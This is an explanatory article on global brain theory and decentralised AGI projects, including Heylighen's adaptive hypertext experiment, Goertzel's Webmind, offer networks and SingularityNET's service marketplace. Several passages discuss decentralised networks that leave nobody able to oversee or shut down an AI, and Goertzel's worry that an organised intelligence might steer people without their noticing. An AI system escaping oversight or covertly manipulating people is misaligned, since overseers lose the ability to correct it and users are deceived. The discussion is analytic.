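# Global brain collectives and decentralised AGI projects: SingularityNET, Bittensor and others, and how they are governed

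## What a global brain is, and what can be decentralised in an AI project

A global brain is the worldwide network of people, computers and communication links, seen as one system that processes information and solves problems. A decentralised AGI project tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full intellectual range of a person, without any single party owning or controlling the hardware, the models or the decisions. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has worked on both ideas. In 1996 he and Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, founded the small Global Brain Group, and he later founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services that runs on a blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly). Other projects pursue the same goal differently, such as Bittensor, which pays people in its own currency for running AI models.

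### AGI and the global brain

In its broad sense, AGI means any AI system, or group of systems, that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that these definitions tend to merge with the features of whatever the company is offering at the time. Some commentators think AGI is impossible, while Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI.

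The words "or group of systems" matter because whether a network counts as an AGI can depend on whether one grades its members or the whole. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and measures it with ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. The test compares a single system with a single person. The paper leaves aside "economy-level AI", which would have the pooled know-how of many specialists. A network of narrow programs might have that know-how and do the work of a large firm, even though each program would fail the test.

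A global brain differs again, because people are parts of it. In *The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen includes everyone on the planet, their computers and the links between them, and adds that no person, organisation or computer controls the resulting system. In 2017, Heylighen and Lenartowicz gave a shorter definition, reproduced on organism.earth, as the distributed intelligence that emerges as human and technological agents interact over the Internet. In Heylighen's view, AI research tries to create an independently intelligent system, whereas global brain research tries to make existing people and groups more intelligent, which he calls intelligence amplification. An AGI that worked without people would therefore not be a global brain, and a global brain would not need to contain an AGI.

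### A description, a forecast and a proposal

Writers on the global brain make three claims that are easy to confuse: that humanity's network already acts like a brain, that AGI will arise from such a network, and that people ought to build AGI that way.

In his historical review *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen calls the global brain a metaphor for the emerging network, and in the FAQ he concedes that the network needs new technology before it can do much more than store and transmit data. The metaphor has some content, since traders in a market together work out things, such as the price of wheat, that none of them could work out alone. But the definition takes in everybody and everything online, so it is hard to name an observation that would show the network is not a brain.

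Heylighen predicts that something like a global brain will evolve whether or not anyone wants it, because groups that join will gain such an advantage that the rest must imitate them. His global brain is a network that includes people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, instead proposes a "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, in which many AI agents, none of them general, pass tasks to whichever agent has the right skill or tool, and general intelligence appears first in the group. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. One reason it gives is that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so buyers turn to cheaper specialists, and the specialists multiply. The hypothesis would be wrong if one laboratory's single model reached general intelligence first.

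Goertzel, the proposal's best-known advocate, argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) that AGI should run on global networks of machines with no central owner or controller. SingularityNET's mission statement, as reported on the longevity website Lifespan.io's *SingularityNET* page, describes a similar goal of an AGI that depends on no central entity and serves more than the aims of one corporation or country. Goertzel thinks decentralisation rules out some failures but makes others more likely, and he bases his case on a particular design, not on decentralisation alone.

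One can accept the forecast that AGI will arise from an open network and still reject the proposal to found a project to bring that about. Tomašev and colleagues take patchwork AGI seriously partly because it might arrive without anybody noticing, and they respond with a list of safeguards. The proposal makes most sense if the forecast is doubtful, because nobody would need such a project if AGI were bound to arise that way. Much of the confusion between the two comes from the phrase "no one is in control", which Heylighen uses to describe the network and Goertzel uses to state a goal for engineers.

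The projects are driven by the worry that a few companies or states could control AGI. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that greater intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity, so the best systems become larger and more expensive, and the few parties able to afford them may capture all the value they produce. It warns that the "default path" could then be a concentration of power in those parties or in the AI itself, but argues that people and legislators can still choose otherwise. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) adds specialised chips, cloud services, talent and routes to market to the list of bottlenecks, and proposes training on consumer machines as a way around them. The worry has some basis in late 2026, since the strongest models come from a few centralised companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI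 and Google.

### Ten people and one model

The projects share a vocabulary, mostly from cryptocurrency, that can be explained with a small invented example. Ten people who have never met want an AI model that identifies crop diseases from photographs. Together they put up $100,000, but none of them trusts any other to hold the money or keep the accounts.

These projects start with a **blockchain**. Each member's computer keeps a copy of the accounts. The computers check each payment by a fixed procedure and add it to the record in a batch, or block. Every block contains a cryptographic link to the one before, so a member who alters an old entry breaks the chain, and the others can see it. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), written for the US standards institute NIST, calls such records tamper-resistant rather than unchangeable, because a party with most of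 the resources used to make new blocks can outpace the rest and replace recent ones.

The ten use the blockchain to run a **smart contract**, a program that carries out payments or other rules automatically. Theirs holds the $100,000 and pays a bill whenever more than half the votes favour it. The contract can work only with data that somebody feeds into it. It counts votes without error, but it cannot check whether a diagnosis was right, or whether the engineer whose bill it paid trained the model at all. Programmers call this the oracle problem. It is serious for any network that wants to pay for good AI answers, because the blockchain does not by itself record the quality of an answer.

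The contract also issues 1,000 **tokens**, tradable units that members use to pay for diagnoses and to vote, at one token for every $100 put in. Ada put in $40,000 and has 400 tokens. Ben has 120, and the other eight members have 60 each. With one vote per token, Ada and Ben together have 520 votes and can overrule the other eight, who have 480. If four of those eight don't vote, Ada can win alone, with 400 votes against 360. A rule of one vote per person would remove her advantage if it could be enforced, but that is hard on an open blockchain because anyone can create accounts without proving who they are, and Ada could vote from forty of them.

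**Stake** means tokens that a holder locks up to gain influence over a network and income from it. Suppose the contract shares out each payment of new tokens in proportion to stake, and Ada locks all 400 of her tokens while the others lock 200 between them. She then receives two thirds of each payment. After a payment of 100 new tokens, her share of all tokens rises from 40% to a little over 42%, and her votes rise with it.

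The ten members, with their tokens and their contract, now form a **DAO** (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members decide by voting on a blockchain. *What is a DAO?*, a guide on the Ethereum blockchain's website, lists other ways to allot the votes. Members can admit newcomers by proposal and give them shares, or they can grant voting power for work done, as a reputation that nobody can buy or transfer. Holders can also delegate their votes to someone who follows the business more closely. Reputation would take away Ada's advantage, but the members would then have to settle who decides which work counts.

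Finally, the founders set up a **foundation**, a legal body with a board, and give it part of the money. They do this because few legal systems recognise a DAO (the Ethereum guide lists Wyoming, Vermont and the Virgin Islands as places with some form of DAO law), and the group needs someone to sign a lease and employ the engineer. Power is then split between the members and the board, which can disregard the members' votes unless the foundation's statutes bind it to them.

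### Six layers of decentralisation

Whether the crop-disease model is decentralised depends on the definition. *Defining Decentralization* (2026) shows how engineers can call the same system decentralised under one definition and centralised under another. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a model on their own data and send their updates to a central server that merges them. Those who classify networks by the shape of their connections, as the engineer Paul Baran did, call this centralised because every device connects to one hub. Much of the machine-learning literature calls similar arrangements decentralised because the data and the training are spread across many devices.

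Other writers distinguish several kinds of decentralisation. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, separate data, computation and coordination, and criticise federated learning for keeping coordination centralised. *SoK* (2024), a survey of AI systems built on blockchains, has separate criteria for data, model ownership and governance, but counts a system as decentralised if it meets "some or all" of them. Read literally, that would include a network where users keep their data but one company owns the model and writes the rules.

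For judging who controls an AI project, six layers matter. The table applies them to the group of ten.

| Layer | What to ask | In the group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Who owns the machines that train and run the model? | Each member runs a copy at home. |
| Code and model weights | Who can read, copy and alter the program and the learned numbers that make up the model? | All ten have copies; only the engineer can publish a new version. |
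| Money | Who holds the funds, and who receives the income? | The contract and the foundation hold the funds; Ada collects two thirds of the income. |
| Power over the rules | Who can change the fees, the voting weights or the contract? | Ada and Ben, with more than half the tokens. |
| Safety oversight | Who tests the model, looks for misuse and can demand a correction? | Nobody has the job. |
| Power to stop the system | Who can shut it down for everyone? | Nobody; each member can switch off one copy. |

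A larger project can just as easily be decentralised in one layer and centralised in another. For example, a model might run on a thousand volunteers' machines that automatically install updates from one account, with a single developer holding the password. She can raise the fees, shut out a customer or replace the model overnight, so control is centralised even though the hardware is not. A cooperative that rents a single data centre and lets its thousand members vote on every change has centralised hardware but decentralised control.

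Large companies can also spread their hardware across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that methods for training one model across separate sites will help the leading AI companies get around energy limits and so reinforce their dominance. The paper also describes an opportunity for outsiders to pool their own computers, possibly even those with consumer graphics cards. Both groups can use much the same engineering, but they differ in who owns the machines and who directs the work.

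The number of voters in an organisation doesn't show who controls its money and rules. According to *What is a DAO?*, an organisation with thousands of voting members may keep its funds in a wallet controlled by five to twenty trusted people, and the members rely on those people to carry out the vote. In Nouns DAO, by contrast, a majority vote with a quorum triggers payment automatically, unless the founders veto it.

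People also maintain the software that the voting runs on. Yaga and colleagues reject the popular claim that no one controls a blockchain, because developers, the operators who publish new blocks and ordinary users each have some influence over it. In 2013 a faulty release of the main Bitcoin program split the record into two competing chains, and the developers decided which one would survive. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, a smart contract on Ethereum, and took about $50 million. According to the Ethereum guide, not even the owners can modify a live contract, but most of the community moved to a new version of the blockchain that returned the money. A minority kept the old version under the name Ethereum Classic. Most people would probably call that a good outcome, but it means that the people who could rewrite the ledger and persuade others to follow had the final say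 over the contract's rules.

Unlike the other layers, safety oversight and the power to stop a system can in effect disappear when they are spread among many parties. If ten members share the duty to test the model and none of them has to do it, the likely result is the one in the table. A project can give the power to stop the system to one party, to a majority vote or to nobody, and an open network tends to give it to nobody unless its designers plan otherwise. Yaga and colleagues note that a blockchain network may never shut down fully, since a few machines can always keep running it. Heylighen answers the fear of a runaway global brain by saying that it would cease to exist if people decided to stop using the network. But nearly everyone would have to stop together, and where a model earns money for the people who run it, each of them has a reason to carry on.

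## The global brain as a theory and as a design for AI

The idea that a society might have a mind of its own is much older than computer networks, but for most of its history nobody tried to build anything based on it. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen sorts its proponents into three groups: those who saw society as an organism, those who wanted a universal store of knowledge, and those who expected a higher mind to emerge from humanity. He criticises all three, mainly for offering metaphors instead of mechanisms.

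### Organism, encyclopaedia and higher mind

The comparison of society with a living body goes back at least to Aristotle. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer worked it out in detail, writing that a society, like an animal, grows, becomes more complex as it grows, has parts that depend more and more on one another, and outlives the units that compose it. But he did not give society a brain, because consciousness is concentrated in one small part of an animal's body and spread through all the members of a society. Heylighen objects to such comparisons on political grounds, because if everybody has a function in the body, protest starts to look like a disease. When the plebeians of ancient Rome rebelled, for example, the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed them by arguing that the hands should not rise against the other organs.

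Writers in the second family wanted a memory for humanity. In 1935 Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of what is now information science, imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could read any part of it on a screen from an armchair. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia with a large staff to keep it current, which he expected to lead to world peace. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia comes close to this ideal, though a memory does not act or decide. He also thinks these writers trusted too much in planning. A later example is the semantic web, a scheme to label the web's contents so that computers could answer questions from them directly. It has progressed slowly because people cannot agree on one strict set of categories for everything.

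Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, is the best-known member of the third family. He believed that consciousness increases with complexity, and that a "noosphere", a global layer of thought and communication, was forming around the Earth and would end in spiritual union. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, named this the "global brain" in 1982. Russell and Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a complexity theorist, supported the idea by arguing that a brain has about ten billion neurons, that the world would soon have about ten billion people, and that large systems tend to reorganise at a higher level once they have enough parts in close enough contact. Heylighen calls this only a coarse analogy and notes that the usual estimate for the brain has since risen to about 100 billion neurons. The argument would be weak even if the numbers matched,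 because a liver also has billions of cells, and a count of parts does not show how they are connected.

People also differ from neurons in that they can cheat. Heylighen notes that evolution has rarely joined separate organisms into a larger one, as it did when single cells became animals, because free riders take the benefits of cooperation without contributing. He concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism. He and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that conformity could overcome the free-rider problem. In a group whose members communicate closely, the majority tends to impose its rules on the minority, and a free rider is usually a minority of one. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then do better than other groups, and cooperation spreads as communication spreads.

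### A web that learns from its readers

Heylighen's first attempt at a working mechanism was a small website, built with his doctoral student Johan Bollen. They ran it twice for a few weeks in 1995, according to Principia Cybernetica Web. They had noticed that the web, like a brain, had nodes and connections, but that it never learned because links stayed where page authors had put them. *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (Bollen and Heylighen, 1996) describes how they let readers rearrange the links.

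The site had 150 pages, one for each of the 150 most frequent English nouns. Every page had a possible link to every other, and each link had a strength, which began as a small random number below 0.1. A visitor landed on a random noun and saw the ten words with the strongest links from it. The visitor clicked the one that seemed most closely associated, arrived at that word's page, and chose again. After each click, the server applied three rules:

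- **Frequency:** a visitor who goes from A to B adds 1 to the link from A to B.
- **Transitivity:** a visitor who goes from A to B and then to C adds 0.5 to the link from A to C.
- **Symmetry:** a visitor who goes from A to B adds 0.3 to the link from B back to A.

Suppose someone clicks from "school" to "book" and then to "language". The links from "school" to "book" and from "book" to "language" each gain 1, and their reverses each gain 0.3. The link from "school" to "language", which the visitor never used, gains 0.5. Since untouched links are all below 0.1, "language" now ranks above every untouched word on the "school" page, and the next visitor will probably see it there. The link then gains 1 each time someone clicks it, but other words overtake it if visitors ignore it. This process crudely imitates variation and natural selection, with transitivity and symmetry introducing new links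 and frequency determining which ones survive.

Each run attracted about 600 people, who made about ten clicks each. The page for "mind" started with random links such as "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 clicks across the whole network, the page's top three links were "thought", "idea" and "research", and after 4,200 clicks they were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The finished network also contained clusters that nobody had planned, including one of words about time and another of words about family and the body. Of the 20 strongest links in the second run, at least six had first gained strength from transitivity or symmetry, before visitors began to use them.

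One weakness of the method was that visitors mostly clicked words near the top of the list, which kept those words there. In the first run, without the symmetry rule, almost every path ended in one group of abstract, heavily linked words, and pages outside it had too few visitors for the network to learn much from them. The symmetry rule reduced the problem in the second run by creating links out of that group. A fuller report, *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, gives a correlation of 0.58 between the two final networks, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The runs had different visitors and different random starting orders, so chance can't explain most of the similarity. This suggests that the networks reflected what people had in mind, although there were only two runs.

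Nobody had measured the visitors' own associations either, so Bollen and Heylighen wrote a program that browsed according to a known set of associations and let it train 20 new networks. The trained networks correlated with the program's associations at 0.82 on average, and with one another at 0.79. This is good evidence that the rules can recover an existing structure, but weaker evidence about people, because the program took its associations from the networks that the human visitors had trained.

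A network of this kind can also do a little of what Heylighen calls thinking, through spreading activation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Finding words through spreading activation* explains that a few words get a starting value, which flows along the links in proportion to their strength and adds up where the flows meet. For example, "school" and "book" might both start at 1 and link to "education" with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, while only "school" links to "building", at 0.7. "Education" then receives 1.0 and "building" 0.7, so the network returns "education" as the word that best fits the pair.

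The real web was harder to change than 150 nouns on one server, because transitivity requires the server that holds page A to learn that a reader has gone on from B to C. Pages B and C may be on servers run by other people, so all servers would have to adopt a common protocol. An easier way, Heylighen saw, was to keep all the links and their strengths in one huge central database, like those of the search engines. He disliked this option, writing on Principia Cybernetica Web that it would fit poorly with the distributed nature of the global brain. The centralised approach has more or less prevailed. Heylighen was right about the mechanism, since online shops and video sites now learn from what their users click, but they do this on their own servers, with secret formulas, and without needing the decentralised network he wanted.

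### The World Wide Brain and Webmind

Goertzel proposed his "WorldWideBrain" in 1996, according to Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, and set out the plan in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*. Web pages had just begun to carry small programs as well as text. He argued that each such page could act as a neuron, or better, as a small cluster of neurons, with the links as synapses. Programs on different pages would process one another's output until the whole network settled into a stable pattern, with memory and thought that nobody had programmed into any single part. This mind would at first be separate from people, who would consult it through their screens and later merge with it.

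Goertzel did not think that simply connecting enough programs would produce intelligence. He argued that pieces of cortex wired together at random would not make a working cortex, and that an intelligent system needs "clever organization" as well as clever parts. This is a better argument than the one from the number of neurons, and it means that building such a system depends on knowing how to organise it. Goertzel's proposal was his own psynet model, in which a mind is a community of small agents that recognise patterns in each other and transform each other. He conceded that nobody had definitively demonstrated the theory.

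His argument for using the web instead of building a single large machine was economic. Suppose a laboratory in 1996 orders 100,000 of the best chips and takes three years to get them working together. If chips double in speed every 18 months, the machine will be equal to only 25,000 of the best chips when it is finished, and about 6,000 three years after that. The owners of the world's connected computers, by contrast, continually replace them at their own expense. The arithmetic is right, but the argument leaves out how much faster chips can exchange data inside one building than across the Internet. The companies that now lead in AI have mostly built large machines anyway, accepting that the chips will age.

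Webmind Inc. was Goertzel's attempt to carry out the plan. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), written a week after the company closed, he explains that he never expected to build the global brain himself, since it had to emerge, but he hoped to set it off. He believed that a program that could read the whole Internet, understand much of it and write new information back would push the network into a different state. Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst who had found his writings online, became the first chief executive, and in 1998 her family supplied the first money, enough for a few months. The founders planned to earn more by using parts of the thinking machine to predict financial markets from the news while they worked on it.

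The predictor sold slowly, and the thinking machine took longer than Goertzel had projected. He admits that his design came from academic theory and that he had no experience with large software projects. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* led wealthy readers to invest, a friend made a large loan, and venture capital arrived in early 1999. More than once, the money reached the bank only hours before the staff's pay was due.

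Webmind Inc. went bankrupt in the spring of 2001, after the Internet boom had collapsed. In its bankruptcy notice, the company blamed an overseas media firm that had promised several million dollars and withdrew while the two sides were arranging the transfer. Webmind had produced a search tool, a program that sorted documents by topic or mood, and the market predictor, which was running a small hedge fund. The AI Engine, the part that was supposed to reach human-level intelligence, was due in mid-2002. Unfinished, it contributed only some rules for indexing documents.

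Goertzel blames the project's end more on money than on the design. The engine was never completed, so its end does not show that the psynet model failed, but three years of work had not produced a demonstration that might have persuaded a cautious investor. The intelligence was meant to spread over the whole Internet, but the project relied on a handful of backers for money and stopped when one of them changed its mind.

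### Offer networks and the "AGI Nanny"

In the 2010s Goertzel and Heylighen both turned from information to the economy. Heylighen has two main objections to money. A price is a single number and can't express most of what people care about, and a market responds only to those who can pay, so someone who falls ill and loses their job has less influence on it just when they need more from it. In 2015 Goertzel proposed an alternative, the offer network, in which software matches what people offer with what they want and no money changes hands. In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen worked out how such a network might function.

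The old objection to barter is that two people must each happen to want what the other has. Take three people who cannot trade in pairs:

| Person | Gives | Wants in return |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 12 loaves of bread | 1 bicycle repair |
| Tom | 1 bicycle repair | 3 Spanish lessons |
| Leila | 3 Spanish lessons | 12 loaves of bread |

Maria wants Tom to repair her bicycle, but Tom has no use for her bread. Tom wants Spanish lessons from Leila, but she has no bicycle. Leila wants Maria's bread, but Maria doesn't want to learn Spanish. The software ignores who the people are and stores each offer as a rule with a condition. Tom's rule is "lessons → repair", which means he will do a repair if he gets lessons. To satisfy Maria, the software works backwards from the repair. A repair requires lessons, lessons require bread, and Maria has bread. So Maria bakes for Leila, Leila teaches Tom, and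 Tom mends Maria's bicycle.

The quantities also have to match. Maria gives 12 loaves per repair, Tom a third of a repair per lesson, and Leila a quarter of a lesson per loaf. A loop works only if the product of these rates is at least 1, and here 12 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 1. If Leila wants five loaves per lesson, the product drops to 0.8. She then needs 15 loaves for the three lessons that Tom wants for a repair, but Maria offers only 12, so the exchange fails. With money this would hardly matter, because Leila could take the 12 loaves and a little cash. Heylighen proposes a stock of gifts instead of cash. If a neighbour has put three loaves into the network without conditions, the loop closes again. He expects such gifts to come from generosity, from information that costs nothing to copy, and eventually from automation that makes most goods nearly free.

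More members make a match more likely. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs but 323,400 possible loops of three. A computer can easily search that many. Describing the offers is harder, because the software must know whether Tom's "repair" covers Maria's broken gears. Heylighen says the network would need an agreed set of categories for anything that anyone on Earth might offer or request, a larger version of the problem that held back the semantic web. He thought a network big enough to matter would take several decades.

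The system would also need a defence against people who take and never give. Heylighen proposes a reputation score based on everyone's judgements of everyone else, with more weight given to the judgements of members with high reputations. Members with good reputations would find it easier to get what they ask for. He expects this to be harder to corrupt than a government. But members with high reputations would get both more goods and more influence over other people's reputations. This could recreate the tendency of the rich to get richer, which was one of his reasons for wanting to replace money.

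Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel (2017), in *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance*, compare two ways of organising an economy. In the first, an "AGI Nanny" replaces the central committee and might manage the economy better than the socialist states did. In the second, an old idea called mutualism, people organise economic life by voluntary agreement, with help from offer networks, openly shared resources, records that show buyers how a product was made, and transparent currencies on a blockchain. Goertzel et al. think these technologies could make the voluntary outcome easier to reach.

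The two options may be more similar than they appear. An offer network needs something to match offers, and a single AI system that matched the whole world's offers would be planning the economy. It would differ from the Nanny in that people could turn down a match, and perhaps inspect and replace the program. But the right to refuse does little for someone with nowhere else to trade, and the power to replace the program depends on who controls the code and the rules. Goertzel's own SingularityNET went back to using a currency.

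### What would show that a network thinks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. A collective superintelligence is a group of many smaller intellects that far outperforms any existing mind or organisation across many very general fields. Collectives do best on work that can be split up. A thousand clerks can count a census quickly, but they may never find the proof that one gifted mathematician would. The global brain would be a collective superintelligence if it worked as Heylighen hopes. A patchwork AGI made of narrow agents would also be a collective intelligence, though it might be no cleverer than a person.

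Resemblance to a brain is not evidence for the global brain as a theory or as a design for AI. Explain that Stuff's *The Internet and the brain* quotes the AI researcher Mark Humphrys, who dismissed such comparisons as "vague and unconvincing analogies". Writers who like the comparison sometimes agree. Schmalzried (2025) extends the global brain to cryptocurrencies in *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology*, but states that his analogies are meant to widen interpretation and do not prove anything.

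In an interview with Goertzel for H+ Magazine, Heylighen called the search for an intelligence test a hopeless quest. In his view, one system is clearly more intelligent than another only if it can solve everything the other can and more. With most pairs of very different systems, such as a hedgehog and a magpie, each can do things the other cannot. Goertzel mentioned a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which measures a system's intelligence as a weighted average of its success over all problems. Which system scores higher then depends on the weights. For example, if a network solves eight of ten planning problems and two of ten practical ones, while a person solves five and six, the person wins by 5.5 to 5 with equal weights. With 80% of the weight on planning, the network wins by 6.8 to 5.2.

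A more modest test would be whether the connections improve performance. One could give the same problems to the connected group, to its best member alone, and to the same people and machines without their links. If the connected group does no better, the links are not helping. If it does better, one can scramble the links and see whether the advantage disappears, as it should if organisation matters as much as Goertzel says. Bollen and Heylighen suggest a further condition when they explain that the web of 1996 was not a brain because it stored information but pursued no goal and could not notice and correct its own mistakes.

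By these standards, their network of 150 nouns does fairly well on a very small task. It formed categories that no visitor had planned and dropped links that people rejected. Wikipedia does better because its contributors find and correct errors. Neither comes near the general competence that Bostrom's definition requires. The test can be applied only to parts of the global brain, because there is no unconnected humanity to compare the whole with.

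### The individual in the collective

Many people dislike the idea of humanity as an organism, whether or not it is accurate, because it treats individuals as cells, which have no say in what the organism does. Marxists have objected that the comparison hides the conflicts within a society, and defenders of free markets have objected that it gives totalitarian states an excuse.

Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, argues that a global brain would need its members to differ from one another. If everyone made the same choices, the network would be no smarter than one person. It would also need some common rules, but good rules can add to freedom. Drivers who all keep to the same side of the road can go further and more safely than drivers who each choose a side. He also expects shared rules to weaken governments and corporations, since the rules would apply to them as well.

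The reply about diversity is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's solution to free riding, in which the majority presses everyone else to conform. That pressure applies to beliefs and ideas as well as behaviour, so he can't easily reply that people need to conform only in how they treat one another and may think what they like. The traffic example is also limited, because hardly anyone cares which side of the road people drive on as long as it is the same for all, whereas many of the rules in a global brain would favour some people over others. His own offer network, for instance, would give everyone food, shelter, medical care and education and make alcohol, fashion and jewellery harder to get, and somebody would have to decide which goods to put in each group.

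In the H+ interview Goertzel raised a different worry, that a global brain might influence people without their noticing. Heylighen had said that people would have as much freedom as they wanted, since those who wished to think could go through a long list of options, as with a search engine, and those who did not could take the first. Goertzel doubted that this was enough. He argued that our surroundings have always shaped us without our knowledge, but they are fairly chaotic, and an organised intelligence with its own aims might do so deliberately while people felt as free as ever. He added that he and Heylighen had grown up before the Internet mattered much, and that people raised inside a global brain might not want the freedom it offered them.

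Heylighen replied that culture already does this. People get nearly all their beliefs from others, he said, and few ever question them. A global brain would at least record how it reached its suggestions, so that a person could examine the reasons and reject them. When Goertzel objected that Google does not publish its reasons for ranking one page above another, Heylighen agreed and called commercial secrecy a major obstacle. Without the formulas, he said, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has ranked something higher because somebody paid for it. He offered Wikipedia as the model of openness. Goertzel liked its openness but thought there were a lot of problems in the details of how it was run.

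## SingularityNET: how a market of AI services is meant to become general intelligence

In December 2017 SingularityNET raised about $36 million from the public in under a minute by selling a new token, the currency for a marketplace that the team was still building. Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, had closed after one large backer withdrew.

In the second version of its white paper, SingularityNET (2019) set out a political aim, that everyone should share the benefits of AI, not only a small set of powerful institutions. The technical aim was to join narrow programs together. In the month of the sale, Goertzel complained to Verdict that one AI played Go, another drove a car and another checked credit cards for fraud. He expected an open market to connect them. Many of the services then under development performed small tasks of this kind, such as tracking a person's gaze, detecting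 laughter, or separating the voices of several people talking at once.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Nadia has a program that turns recorded speech into text, and a radio station wants transcripts of its archive. Nadia first lists her program in a registry, which is a smart contract. According to SingularityNET, customers can search the registry for services by organisation, name or tag. The registry holds only a short entry, and details such as the address of Nadia's computer are in a file on IPFS, a file-sharing network outside the blockchain.

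The station then locks 20 tokens in an escrow contract and opens a payment channel to Nadia, which lets them settle many small payments at once. Nadia charges 0.1 tokens per recording. With each request, the station sends a signed note for the total it owes her, starting at 0.1 tokens and rising by 0.1 each time. Each note replaces the last. Her computer checks the signature, runs the model and sends back the text. After 150 recordings, she presents the latest note to the contract and receives 15 tokens. The station gets the other 5 back when the channel expires, and it would get back all 20 if she never presented a note.

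| Step | Does it take place on the blockchain? |
|---|---|
| Nadia registers the service | Yes, except for the file with the details |
| The station locks its tokens | Yes |
| The station sends a recording and a signed note | No |
| The model turns speech into text | No, it runs on Nadia's machine |
| Somebody checks the text | No, and only the station has a reason to |
| Nadia collects her payment | Yes |

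The blockchain therefore records a handful of transactions for 150 pieces of work. This matters because, as *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) points out, a commercial AI service may have to answer thousands of queries a second, and public blockchains typically handle far fewer transactions.

The arrangement protects Nadia, who can see that the money is there before she starts work. It also partly protects the station. If the fortieth transcript is gibberish, the station stops signing notes and has lost 0.1 tokens. But the contract cannot judge a transcript (the oracle problem again), so the station has to notice the bad ones itself. The arrangement works well for cheap, repetitive jobs that are easy to check. If Nadia instead sold a single analysis for 15 tokens, the station would risk the whole sum on one answer.

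### Services that hire other services

A marketplace like this could be useful without having anything to do with AGI. The AGI claim depends on AI services finding, hiring and paying one another without a person arranging it. The original 2017 white paper, as quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, gave this as a main reason for using a cryptocurrency, which would let AI agents exchange work and subcontract very flexibly.

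DEX Screener, a website that tracks token prices, illustrates the idea with a request to summarise a video. A coordinating agent receives the request and hires one agent to transcribe the video and another to summarise the text. Suppose the user pays 10 tokens. The coordinator pays the transcriber 5 and the summariser 2, and keeps 3. If a rival transcriber then offers equally good work for 4, the coordinator can switch and either keep the extra token or lower its price, so the system can improve without anyone redesigning it.

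Goertzel has called such a network an "economy of mind", according to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast interview. In his view, the payments help solve the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a complicated system contributed to a good result. In the lecture example, money flows to the agents that contributed, but blame is harder to assign. If the transcriber writes "fifty" for "fifteen", the summariser will repeat the mistake and the user will complain to the coordinator. The coordinator can find the source of the error only by checking the transcript against the video, which may cost as much as transcribing it again.

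Agents also need to know what other agents can do. SingularityNET proposes the AI-DSL, a language in which services would describe themselves to one another. According to DIA, a company that supplies data to blockchains, services would use it to outsource work, exchange data and negotiate payment. The transcriber might describe itself as accepting up to two hours of English speech and returning plain text for 5 tokens, and the summariser might describe itself as accepting up to 8,000 words. A lecturer who speaks 150 words a minute produces 9,000 words in an hour, so the coordinator could see before paying anybody that the transcript will be too long for the summariser and must be split in two.

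Such a language would meet a real need. The abstract of a paper about SingularityNET, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, lists the lack of common standards among the things that hold AI back. But everyone would have to agree on what counts as a transcript or a summary. The same difficulty slowed the semantic web and would face Heylighen's offer network. A description can also be well formed but false. For example, a service can be described as 98% accurate when its real accuracy is much lower.

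### What trade would have to achieve

For trade among narrow services to add up to general ability, something in the network must be able to divide a new problem into parts that existing services can handle. Working out how to do that is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. A lecture summary divides in an obvious way, but other requests are harder. If a gardener asks why her tomatoes are dying and what she can do about it for less than €50, a coordinator has to work out that it should check the leaves, the recent weather and the price of several remedies, and then weigh the answers.

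The coordinator may already have this ability, in which case it is the AGI, or most of it, and the market supplies its tools. Alternatively, the market may discover good combinations by trial and error, as many coordinators compete and the useful ones earn enough to continue. Intelligence would then emerge from trade, but this would take a lot of trade. With only 100 services, there are 970,200 ways to put three different ones in a row. A market with a thousand paid requests a day would take more than two and a half years to try each chain once on a single kind of problem. Sensible descriptions of the services would rule out most chains in advance, but a person or program would still have to judge the results of the rest.

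The evidence suggests that SingularityNET has had far less traffic than it would need. Mafrur finds that adoption has been gradual, with applications in medical research, translation, robotics and finance, but calls transaction volumes and usage "modest". Many of the services also differ little from what developers can get through ordinary websites or free public collections. Mafrur blames a common problem in new marketplaces, where developers wait for customers and customers wait for something worth buying. A direct test of the AGI claim would measure how often one service hires another, and whether the chains grow longer and more varied over time. Because overall use is low, the results would probably be unimpressive.

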